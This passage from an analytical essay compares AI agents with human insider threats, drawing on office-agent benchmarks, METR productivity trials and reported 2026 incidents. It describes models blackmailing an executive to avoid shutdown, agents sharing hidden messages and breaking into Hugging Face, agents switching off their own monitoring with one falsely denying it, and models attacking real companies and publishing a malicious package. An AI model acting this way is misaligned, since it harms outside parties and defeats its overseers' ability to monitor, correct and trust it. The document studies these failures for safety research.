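*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a first day at work. Its agent gets one employee's mail, chat, calendar, files and business records but no assigned task, and has to work out who the employee is, what they owe other people, and how to do it. The simulated firm has six months of history, and the 120 tasks belong to 44 employees. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported scores from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1 for 17 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, failed to find half of the tasks.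 The strongest models lost most of their marks carrying out tasks they had found.

*AutoBuddy* illustrates what an agent can learn from an organisation's files. A laboratory has trained three versions of a model, and an engineer must recommend one. Version B has the best result, but the laboratory allows comparisons only between versions trained on the same data. B had more data than the others, so the right choice is A. Someone who knew a lot about machine learning but nothing about this laboratory would probably choose B. The agent checks the data and recommends A, having acquired a piece of situated knowledge by reading, within one session.

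It could do so because it had access to the written rule. Chen and colleagues keep a task only if the employee has readable evidence for it, which is fair to the agents but excludes knowledge that exists only in people's heads. A score of 0.70 therefore measures how well an agent finds and uses recorded knowledge.

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents as interns whose instructions deliberately leave out something essential, such as a password, a manual or a spoken request. The intern has to search the files or ask a simulated colleague. GLM-5 did best, completing 45 per cent of the tasks. On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.24 alone and 0.83 with hints from people. The model was the same both times, so most of the shortfall came from failing to find out or work out what it needed to know, rather than from being unable to do the work once it knew.

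GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably need fewer hints. The simulated colleagues are a more lasting limitation. They give the agent a clue when it meets a condition set by Fu et al., and the score doesn't depend on whether the question seemed odd. At the pump manufacturer, however, if anyone other than the bid coordinator asks about a bid, the head of sales wonders why.

### METR's trials in real projects

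Real workplaces have longer histories than simulated ones. In the first half of 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

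These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five. One was that the AI lacked the developers' undocumented knowledge. One developer said the AI often acted like a new contributor and didn't pick the right place to make a change. Another described a line of code that looked unnecessary but had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions. Unlike the AI, he knew what data the program would have to handle, and he found this sort of thing very hard to explain to it.

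The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from what the developers said. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative, and they didn't test this explanation directly, for example by writing down the missing knowledge and giving it to the AI for half of the tasks.

The AI was more useful on parts of the work that were new to the developers. One had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when someone records a change, and estimated that the AI saved him three hours. Another asked how his own project tested a certain feature, and the AI found a function he hadn't known existed. The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks the developers knew well, which is roughly what one would expect if the AI had broad general knowledge but no experience of the project.

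METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and this time the results suggested that AI saved time. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial (range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for 47 new recruits (range 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those METR asked were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

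METR's other recent estimates are higher and rest on weaker methods. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as with AI, which METR treats as a soft upper limit. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed in 2025, gave lower estimates of the value of AI to their work than any other group.

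So AI tools very probably help experienced developers more than they did in early 2025, but none of the later results isolates the effect of undocumented knowledge. If a lack of it were the main obstacle, the new recruits might have gained more than the returning developers, because some of the recruits worked on smaller and younger projects, which have less history to know. In the central estimates the returning developers gained more, but the ranges overlap so much that this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

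The developers could also supply some of what the AI lacked. When it put a change in the wrong place, someone who had been there for five years could move it. The trials are therefore a poor guide to how an AI would do when working against the people around it. A misaligned AI could ask its users where a change belongs, since that is ordinary work, but it could hardly ask which irregularities they would overlook.

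### Reading speed

An AI's advantage over a newcomer is largest in reading. For a rough estimate of how much there is to read, suppose the pump manufacturer has 200 employees who each write 20 emails or chat messages a day, 250 days a year, at 60 words a message. If the firm has kept five years of them, it has 5 million messages, containing 300 million words. Another 100,000 documents of 1,000 words each bring the total to 400 million words.

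Nora, the new sales assistant, reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. AI models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Styles and Miller count four characters as one token, so if a word and the space after it take six characters, a word is about 1.5 tokens. Suppose one AI agent reads 2,000 tokens a second, including pauses to take notes.

| What there is to read | Words | Nora | One AI agent |
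|---|---|---|---|
| The whole firm: five years of messages and all documents | 400 million | more than 13 working years | about 3.5 days |
| A ten-person sales office: one year of messages | 3 million | 5 working weeks | about 38 minutes |

The agent's speed is a guess, but at a tenth of that speed it would still cover the whole firm in five weeks. The sales office is the more realistic comparison, because few insiders need to know a whole organisation. Ames gathered much of what he sold from his own desk. And an agent with Nora's log-in would see only her mailbox and the shared folders, not the directors' messages to each other.

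The table exaggerates the difference in learning time, because a sensible newcomer wouldn't read a year of old messages. Nora reads what people send her and asks about the rest. She can ask the bid coordinator and learn in ten minutes what would take her days to find in the archive. But she has to know what to ask, and the coordinator may remember the question.

Human cases therefore overstate how long an AI would take to learn anything that a newcomer learns from text. An AI with the same access as Manning and Teixeira could probably have learned in hours or days what was on the network and where, however much of their few months in post they spent finding this out.

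### Memory between sessions

A new employee remembers what she learned the day before, but an AI agent may not, because a language model normally doesn't change while people use it. The model works from the text it is given, so unless somebody has set the agent up to keep notes, it starts the next session without what it learned in the last one. In the *AutoBuddy* test, the agent begins each day from an empty state and works out again who the employee is.

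Starting afresh sets the agent back less than it would a person. At the speed assumed above, it could reread a year of the sales office's messages every morning in 38 minutes. It can recover anything it learned from the files, which are still there, but not what it learned only by trying. Suppose that on Monday it asks the head of sales about a bid, and her answer shows that she finds the question strange. If her answer isn't in a message the agent can reopen, it may ask her again in Tuesday's session.

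The amount of text an agent can hold in one session is also limited. If the limit is a million tokens, the firm's whole archive would fill 600 sessions. The agent could take notes in each session and read them all in one more, but each set of notes could then be only about 1,000 words long and would have to summarise some 670,000. The notes would probably leave out a single sentence in an old thread mentioning that the second manager never looks at the bids. The agent could find that sentence later by searching, but only if it already suspected something of the kind.

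Keeping notes doesn't guarantee that an agent learns from them. Fu and colleagues tested their AI interns on a second day, with the same kinds of task but different details. After the first day, the agents found out what they had missed and wrote down lessons. GPT-4o's score then fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33, though both improved slightly on hard tasks. The agents often failed at a different step on the second day, so the lesson from the first didn't apply, and on easy tasks the few lessons they had seem to have misled them. The study tested one memory system with two models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. By contrast, the developers Zhou and Mockus followed were still improving after three years.

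If an agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, human cases overstate how quickly it learns things that only experience can teach. After 12 weeks in a post, Winner had perhaps sixty working days of experience to draw on, while such an agent would have only its current session. Good notes would reduce this disadvantage and might even reverse it. When Nora leaves, most of what she knows about the office goes with her, but a new agent can start with everything the last one wrote down.

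### Unrecorded knowledge

Employees also learn by being in the building and getting to know people. Nora overhears half of a phone call, or sees who goes quiet when the finance director comes in. Someone who had read the pump manufacturer's entire archive would still not know what people had settled by phone, which rules people quote but don't follow, or whether anyone ever checks the log of who opened the bid folder.

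Zhou and Mockus use "micro-practices" to mean the small habits people use to get routine work done. They note that organisations usually leave these undocumented or document them incorrectly, and that people learn them by doing the work. An incorrect document can mislead a reader more than a missing one. For example, if a staff manual wrongly says that two managers check a bid, an agent that relies on the manual will expect a check that doesn't happen.

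But Zhou and Mockus also think that researchers can recover many of these habits from records of who changed what, and when. These records show what people actually do, which may differ from what they say or believe they do. The pump manufacturer's file history might show that the second manager hasn't opened a bid in three years. Nobody has written this down, and Nora might take a year to realise it, but an agent with access to the history could work it out in minutes. So an AI can quickly learn some of what people learn gradually by being there.

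Zhou and Mockus's own example suggests that traces of past work can be a much better guide in one organisation than in another. They studied how two open-source projects, Mozilla and Gnome, sorted fault reports. Mozilla had more than 85 products, many of which depended on one another. Even its developers assigned 18 per cent of reports to the wrong product, and people who weren't developers got 29 per cent wrong. Zhou and Mockus describe a statistical tool that learned from past assignments and flagged those that were probably mistaken. It was usable at Gnome but didn't work well at Mozilla, possibly because Mozilla relied more on volunteers.

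Human insiders relied on things they had seen, such as the discs that people carried in and out of Manning's base or the uncontrolled printing on Teixeira's night shifts. An AI reading the same units' files would have learned neither fact unless someone had written about it, for example in an email. Estimates of learning speed based on human cases are therefore too high for this kind of knowledge, because a person picks it up in a few weeks without trying and an AI may never come across it.

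An AI wouldn't need all of this knowledge. It doesn't have to carry discs past a guard, and the mood of a night shift matters less to it because it never enters the room. It would still need to know how people and monitoring systems react to what it does on the network. Files may contain some of that information, such as an old exchange in which the security team asks an employee why he downloaded a folder.

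### Doing the job and knowing what others notice

High scores on office tests don't establish that an agent has this last kind of knowledge, because the tests mostly grade results. WorkBench compares the office's final records with the correct ones, regardless of the route the agent took. Chen and colleagues also judge their agent by what it changed in the workspace, although on document tasks it earns some marks for reading the records that the right answer depends on. Neither test measures whether a colleague watching the agent work would have found anything strange.

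In some respects, these tests reward behaviour that would make a person conspicuous. Chen and colleagues instruct their agent to open every message a human sent during the period, and only then decide which ones matter. In the interns' test, Gemini-3-Flash scored higher than GPT-5.1 and used its tools nearly four times as often (232 times per scenario, compared with 62), which a human intern would probably have to explain.

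Learning how to do the work doesn't teach people what their colleagues notice, either. A developer who puts a change in the wrong place hears about it from a reviewer, often within days, and improves. But when colleagues notice something and decide not to mention it, the employee rarely finds out. This may be why long service helps less than one would expect, as it did when Aldrich Ames, a longtime CIA officer, faced the polygraph.

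## AI models in insider positions: experiments and the incidents of 2026

Benchmarks such as WorkBench measure how well AI agents do ordinary office work. Evidence about harmful acts comes instead from experiments in which researchers put a model into a fictional company and give it a reason to misbehave, and from a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents broke into real systems or switched off real safeguards.

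### A mailbox with a secret in it

The best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), grew out of a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The larger study put 16 models in similar situations in simulated companies. In the blackmail scenario, an executive planned to shut the model down that day. According to TechTalks' *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*, the model threatened to tell his wife and superiors about his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

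Most of the leading models did this most of the time. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Either condition could lead models to act harmfully, but they behaved as intended when neither was present.

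To make the threat, a model had to know when the shutdown would happen, who was behind it, what he was hiding and from whom. The models picked up this situated knowledge in one session, but they had to read only a handful of emails, which Anthropic had written for the purpose. By the earlier estimate, the ten-person sales office at the pump manufacturer sends about 50,000 messages a year, and in most years probably none of them would give anyone leverage over the head of sales. The experiment is good evidence that models recognise leverage when they come across it, but it is a poor guide to how often they would come across any.

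It also didn't test whether the blackmail would work, because each run ended soon after the model sent its message. A real executive might have given in. He might equally have forwarded the email to the IT department, and the threat would have failed early and visibly. The outcome depends on the man's character, which is hard to judge from a few emails.

Critics objected that the scenario read like a story with an obvious ending. The mailbox held little besides a shutdown, an affair and a deadline, so a model trained on a lot of fiction might simply continue the plot. Anthropic conceded in the study that placing the important facts so close together could have had this effect. But it also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those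 in which it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the model only playing along with an obvious test, though what a model writes about its situation doesn't reliably show why it acts.

Anthropic has since reported that its later models hardly ever blackmail anyone in this scenario. That may be a real improvement, but the scenario has been public since 2025, and newer models more often recognise that they are in a test.

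### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet connection. It could fetch software packages from a store on OpenAI's network, which many agents shared. The agents were therefore insiders with narrow access at OpenAI and outsiders at Hugging Face.

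The agents' reason to misbehave arose during the work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. METR found that some of them were impossible because of faults in the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

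On the evening of 8 July, a stuck agent found a way to leave messages for others in the package store. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually did. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary of the full report that within four hours they had a general way of producing the flags. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face logins exposed on the public internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, an agent was running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. About 700 of them took part.

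The learning probably took longer than three days. OpenAI reports that it had trained the main model while agents in training were already leaving each other notes in the same store. The training also rewarded some related kinds of cheating. The model may therefore have started in July with habits that suited OpenAI's network, much as Ames started his post with years of experience on Soviet cases.

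The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. They could produce the right flag on the first night, but they had read a public paper about ExploitGym that describes a second check on whether an agent got the flag by the intended route. OpenAI's version had no such check, yet the agents spent days trying to get past one. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, their scores did not improve.

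Relying on the pump manufacturer's staff manual, with its rule that two managers check each bid, could easily lead to the same mistake. The paper described the test as its makers had designed it, but the agents lacked the local knowledge of how OpenAI had set it up. They tried to get it by experiment. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, at the risk of failing their tasks, to send the others information about the scoring. As titotal points out, experiments risk exposure, but here an agent with little time left could take that risk for hundreds of others.

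Hundreds of the 1,200 agents worked from the same false belief, partly because they passed it on to each other. Their judgements were far from independent, so their large number didn't protect them from error.

Many of the agents noted in their reasoning, which models write out before they act, that Hugging Face was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack.

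### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to see this coming.

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were leaving messages in the package store, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop.
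- **4 July.** The agents' heavy traffic knocked out the package store. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it, and closed the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents built a new message board.

Staff noticed the July outage, repaired the damage and carried on, but the leaders who handled it didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Snowden also crashed a server in Hawaii, but he did so through an ordinary mistake at work, whereas the July outage came directly from the unauthorised activity. The outage was very nearly the visible early failure that Lee and titotal expect.

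Hugging Face was quicker. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security signals, detected the intrusion, and it cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network started an investigation there. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins that OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this is how OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. The CIA also noticed its losses in 1985 without knowing who had caused them, but Ames wasn't arrested until more than eight years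 later. OpenAI found out nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it had written records of most of what they had done.

The contrast between the two companies fits the idea that insiders are harder to notice than outsiders, who have to probe. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). That mapping set off alarms within days. At OpenAI, the agents had left their first message on 12 May using a login the company had given them, and they kept finding ways to communicate for ten weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on Hugging Face was also far more conspicuous than a note in a package store.

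METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The dates are fairly certain, since OpenAI and Hugging Face give much the same ones. It is less certain why the agents under investigation acted as they did, because the evidence is mostly what those agents wrote.

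### Routine instructions taken as permission

Two later cases at OpenAI were closer to everyday office work. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a program's monitoring to match an example while moving the program to a new system. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

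Neither agent needed to learn much before it could do damage. Each had permission to change code, the safeguard was part of what it was changing, and each did the damage during a single job. Snowden, by the official account, needed 15 weeks in Hawaii before he began copying, but these agents did not need to know where anything valuable was or who would want it.

The agents misjudged how far an instruction reached. An employee told not to message anyone while looking through the chat history understands that this doesn't apply to the burglar alarm. Nobody would write that down, so the agent in the first case may not have known it. But both agents considered in their reasoning whether to keep the monitoring, then decided that their instructions allowed them to weaken it. OpenAI has not determined whether they followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, according to The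 Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

If misreading explained everything, some agents should err in the other direction and add alerts that nobody wanted. Perhaps some do, but nobody would publish a report about an extra alert. The false denial is harder to explain as a misread instruction, although agents also make honest errors when they describe their own work.

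The same article mentions several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off. Such mistakes are a problem for anyone relying on early failures as a warning, because they make later failures harder to see. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes responding to some of the failures it saw by pausing internal use of a new model and turning the failures into tests for later versions.

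### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and a longer assessment in September that added a fourth incident. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access and asked the model to retrieve a flag from an invented target, but set no limits on where it could look. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

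The models therefore started with a false description of their surroundings, which people had given them. The cases are informative because they show how the models responded to evidence that the description was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its reasoning it recognised that the company was real, but assumed it must be part of the exercise because it had the right name and could be reached. When Anthropic replayed parts of a run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

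Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet within about 30 of its 1,881 actions. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install software, to get the invented company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get the email address and phone number it needed for an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for the number. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of these systems leaked a login, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

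Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated. One reason was that the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. The model presumably found the date odd because most of its training text was older. When the security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

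### Ignorance or a convenient belief

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had changed its mind, largely because of experiments on the transcripts.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies attributed 79 per cent of it to real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could therefore recognise a real system, but something about being in the middle of the task interfered.

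Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of the task's limits quickly lost their effect. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 per cent when the reminder had come three steps earlier.

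An unreleased research model behaved somewhat better. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it on what turned out to be the real internet. The model spent a long time testing whether that internet was real, decided it was a perfect copy, and broke into neighbouring computers that it took for other contestants' targets. Late in the run it found the name of a real company and stopped. That may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point. When Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning a broken task, it used the command in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. OpenAI also names the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause of its own incident.

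According to these results, Mythos 5 had the knowledge but didn't act on it, so ignorance is a poor description of what went wrong. Its belief that nothing was real happened to let it carry on with its task. CIA officers who doubted that the agency could have a mole similarly spent years finding other explanations for its losses. An agent that explains evidence away may not improve much with time in the job, whereas one that simply lacks information about the organisation will make fewer mistakes as it reads more.

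How far this applies to newer models is uncertain. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The later models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

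Anthropic began its review on 23 July and the next day found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic found this incident only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

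Investigators had to reconstruct what Ames had done, whereas Anthropic had a complete record of the models' actions and written reasoning all along but had not read it closely enough. Anthropic tested new monitors that review the reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other new monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

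| Incident | Access that people had granted | What the agent got wrong | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | a sandbox and an internal package store | how OpenAI scored the test | Hugging Face after about 2 days, OpenAI after 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | code containing safeguards | how far an instruction reached | by 20 October, at most 17 days after the first case |
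| Claude Opus 4.7 | a test network, with the internet open by mistake | which company was the target | 24 July, up to 3 months later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | the same | whether the internet was real | PyPI within an hour, Anthropic on 24 July |
| Anthropic's research model | the same | whether the internet was real, and whose computers it had found | 24 July, up to 3 months later |

### Planted clues and missing cases

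The experiments and the incidents have nearly opposite weaknesses. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic could remove the threat and the conflict and see the blackmail stop, which is good evidence about causes, but it had also supplied everything the models needed to know. Nobody planted the Hugging Face logins or the company with the unlucky name, so the incidents show that agents find such things for themselves, but nobody can rerun that week in July with one fact changed. Anthropic's replays of real transcripts fall somewhere in between. They start from a real situation, but the transcript may already contain harmful steps, and the model may continue partly because it has already taken them.

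The known incidents are also a selective sample, like collections of convicted fraudsters. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Outside researchers made this public. OpenAI had known for weeks but chose not to disclose it because it resembled cases the company had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective then found several more sites where the agents had apparently been active. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

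Anthropic's second search comes closest to a full count. It covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access, so the search would have missed an agent that misused an office mailbox without leaving the company's network.

Most of the incidents also began in hacking tests, which ran without the usual safeguards and in which the agents were told to break into something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another such case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. A model working in a sales office is not told to attack anything. Only the October cases in the table arose in everyday work, and they involved single coding jobs. None of this evidence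 concerns an AI that has worked in one office for months.

### Mistakes that did not stop the harm

Lee and titotal were right that AI agents would misjudge real institutions. OpenAI's agents misunderstood how the company's own test worked, which is the sort of local fact that Lee describes as locked up in private databases. The mistake didn't stop them from breaking into Hugging Face, because that didn't require knowing how OpenAI scores a test. Opus 4.7 likewise got into a company's database while wrong about its reason for being there.

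Ignorance even made some of the harm worse. If OpenAI's agents had known on the first night that the flag was enough, most would have had no reason to go near Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had evidence that nobody had authorised the attack. In the argument from visible early failure, a lack of situated knowledge counts as protection. That may be true for an agent with a harmful plan, but an agent with an ordinary task and few scruples about how to finish it can do damage because it doesn't know where the task ends.

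People eventually took the failures as a warning, but only after the break-in. OpenAI then locked away the main model, stopped training it and shut down the test. Its disclosure probably helped Anthropic find its own incidents sooner. The smaller failures of May, June and early July had led only to repairs and a restart.

These agents also made little effort to avoid human attention. They tampered with some of their own records, but Greenblatt reports that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its cases tried to conceal anything. An agent that wanted to keep its access would have had good reason not to crash the package store on 4 July.

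## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Cases of human insiders are still more relevant evidence than the 2026 incidents about an AI that works in one office for months. Their relevance depends on what such an AI has in common with people like Ames and Montes, and those who have made the comparison disagree about this.

### Five ways of drawing the comparison

Pistillo and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the potential insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that damage national security, whether intended or not, and AI models now have the access and can take such actions. The conclusion follows easily because the definition is so broad. It leaves out how long an insider takes to act, when the motive arises and how likely somebody is to notice, so two insiders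 could differ in all of these and still count as indistinguishable. Pistillo and colleagues also concede that models that misbehave in laboratory tests won't necessarily do so once deployed.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, are more cautious, warning that humans and AI systems differ so much that any comparison is dangerous. They then propose describing both by the same variables, such as how much access an insider has and how far an outsider directs it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use the human evidence even more modestly, as one outside check on a safety argument about a coding agent at a fictional robotics company.

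In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) compares AI workers with Facebook's users and engineers. Facebook restrains its many users with automatic rules that hold whatever a user types. It can't restrain its engineers that way because their work requires much finer control of its systems, so it has colleagues approve their riskier steps. Shlegeris argues that AI workers would need an engineer's access, though he says he isn't sure of this, and that they could be as hard to outnumber as the users. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adopts his point.

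Several people with IT experience disagreed in the replies. One described AI as the next step in automation after scripts and macros, and thought calling it an insider showed a lack of exposure to real IT work. Another guessed that a company could get at least 80 per cent of the benefit with no more than 20 per cent of the access.

Graves prefers counterintelligence as the model, because it has always dealt with trusted people whose thinking their employer can't see. She sets a narrower threshold than Pistillo, requiring the system to have trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what the institution believes. Her closest parallel is Kim Philby, who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 while spying for Moscow, and so helped decide what his own service thought about the Soviet Union.

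Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the slow pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and that institutions are a source of stability in the meantime. They are not writing about insiders, but their argument matters for the larger acts that an insider might attempt. It matters much less for a leak.

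### Access

New employees usually get access in stages, as Montes did at the DIA. An AI can have all its access on the first day, and Martin and Mercer expect it to have more than a person would on average, because organisations buy these systems to process large amounts of information. GenAI.mil, the US military's platform, had more than 1.3 million users by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote, and models were running on classified networks. They also mention reports that a developer had further trained models on the defence department's data. Such a model might hold information about the department before its first task.

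The practitioners said that none of this access is strictly necessary. One pointed out that software, unlike a person, won't resign if it has to repeat one step a thousand times and ask permission each time, so an employer can give it a few rows of a database for one task and then take them away. Others doubted that companies would bother, since an agent that does the whole job is cheaper and easier to set up. Someone replied that human developers would also work faster with full control of the company's live systems, but most companies don't give it to them.

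The practitioners are right about what is possible, and about what happens in some companies. Where an employee gives a coding tool a task, checks the result and submits it under their own name, the tool is hardly an insider. An agent restricted to a few rows of data also learns almost nothing about the office, so we can learn little about it from the human cases. But the scale of the military deployments suggests that many organisations will give AI broad access because it is convenient. An AI with that access can act sooner than a newcomer who is waiting for permissions. Its misuse of that access is also harder to spot, because reading widely is part of its job, as moving files was part of Snowden's.

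### When the motive arises

Most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, but an AI whose aims date from its training has them from the start of every job. The five-year average delay in the fraud studies therefore doesn't apply to it. Ana Montes, who joined the DIA intending to spy, is a much better comparison.

An AI can also become a threat after it is deployed. Martin and Mercer suggest that new data might change its behaviour, or that well-meaning developers might gradually alter its instructions until it does something nobody wanted. OpenAI's agents acquired their reason to break into Hugging Face during their task. Even then, this took hours or days, compared with years for most fraudsters.

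When an insider develops a motive after joining, investigators can sometimes spot a change in the person, such as falling into debt or buying a house they can't afford. Such signs may not be common. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), which draws on CERT's collection of roughly 1,100 cases, found signs of disgruntlement in only 51, 34 of which involved IT sabotage. Still, an AI that has had the same aims all along would show no change at all.

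In principle, somebody could find a misaligned model's aims before deployment, because the model already has them when its developer tests it. No background check on Ames in 1962 could have found a motive that he acquired more than twenty years later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) denies that such tests can work against what it calls the agentic insider threat, but this is true only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly when tested. Experiments are needed to find out how many misaligned models would pass. The survey also calls the human analogy precise, on the grounds that the most dangerous human insiders have absorbed a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals. Ames and Montes don't fit that description, because he wanted money, she wanted to help Nicaragua and Cuba, and both knew that their employers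 would object.

### Outside help

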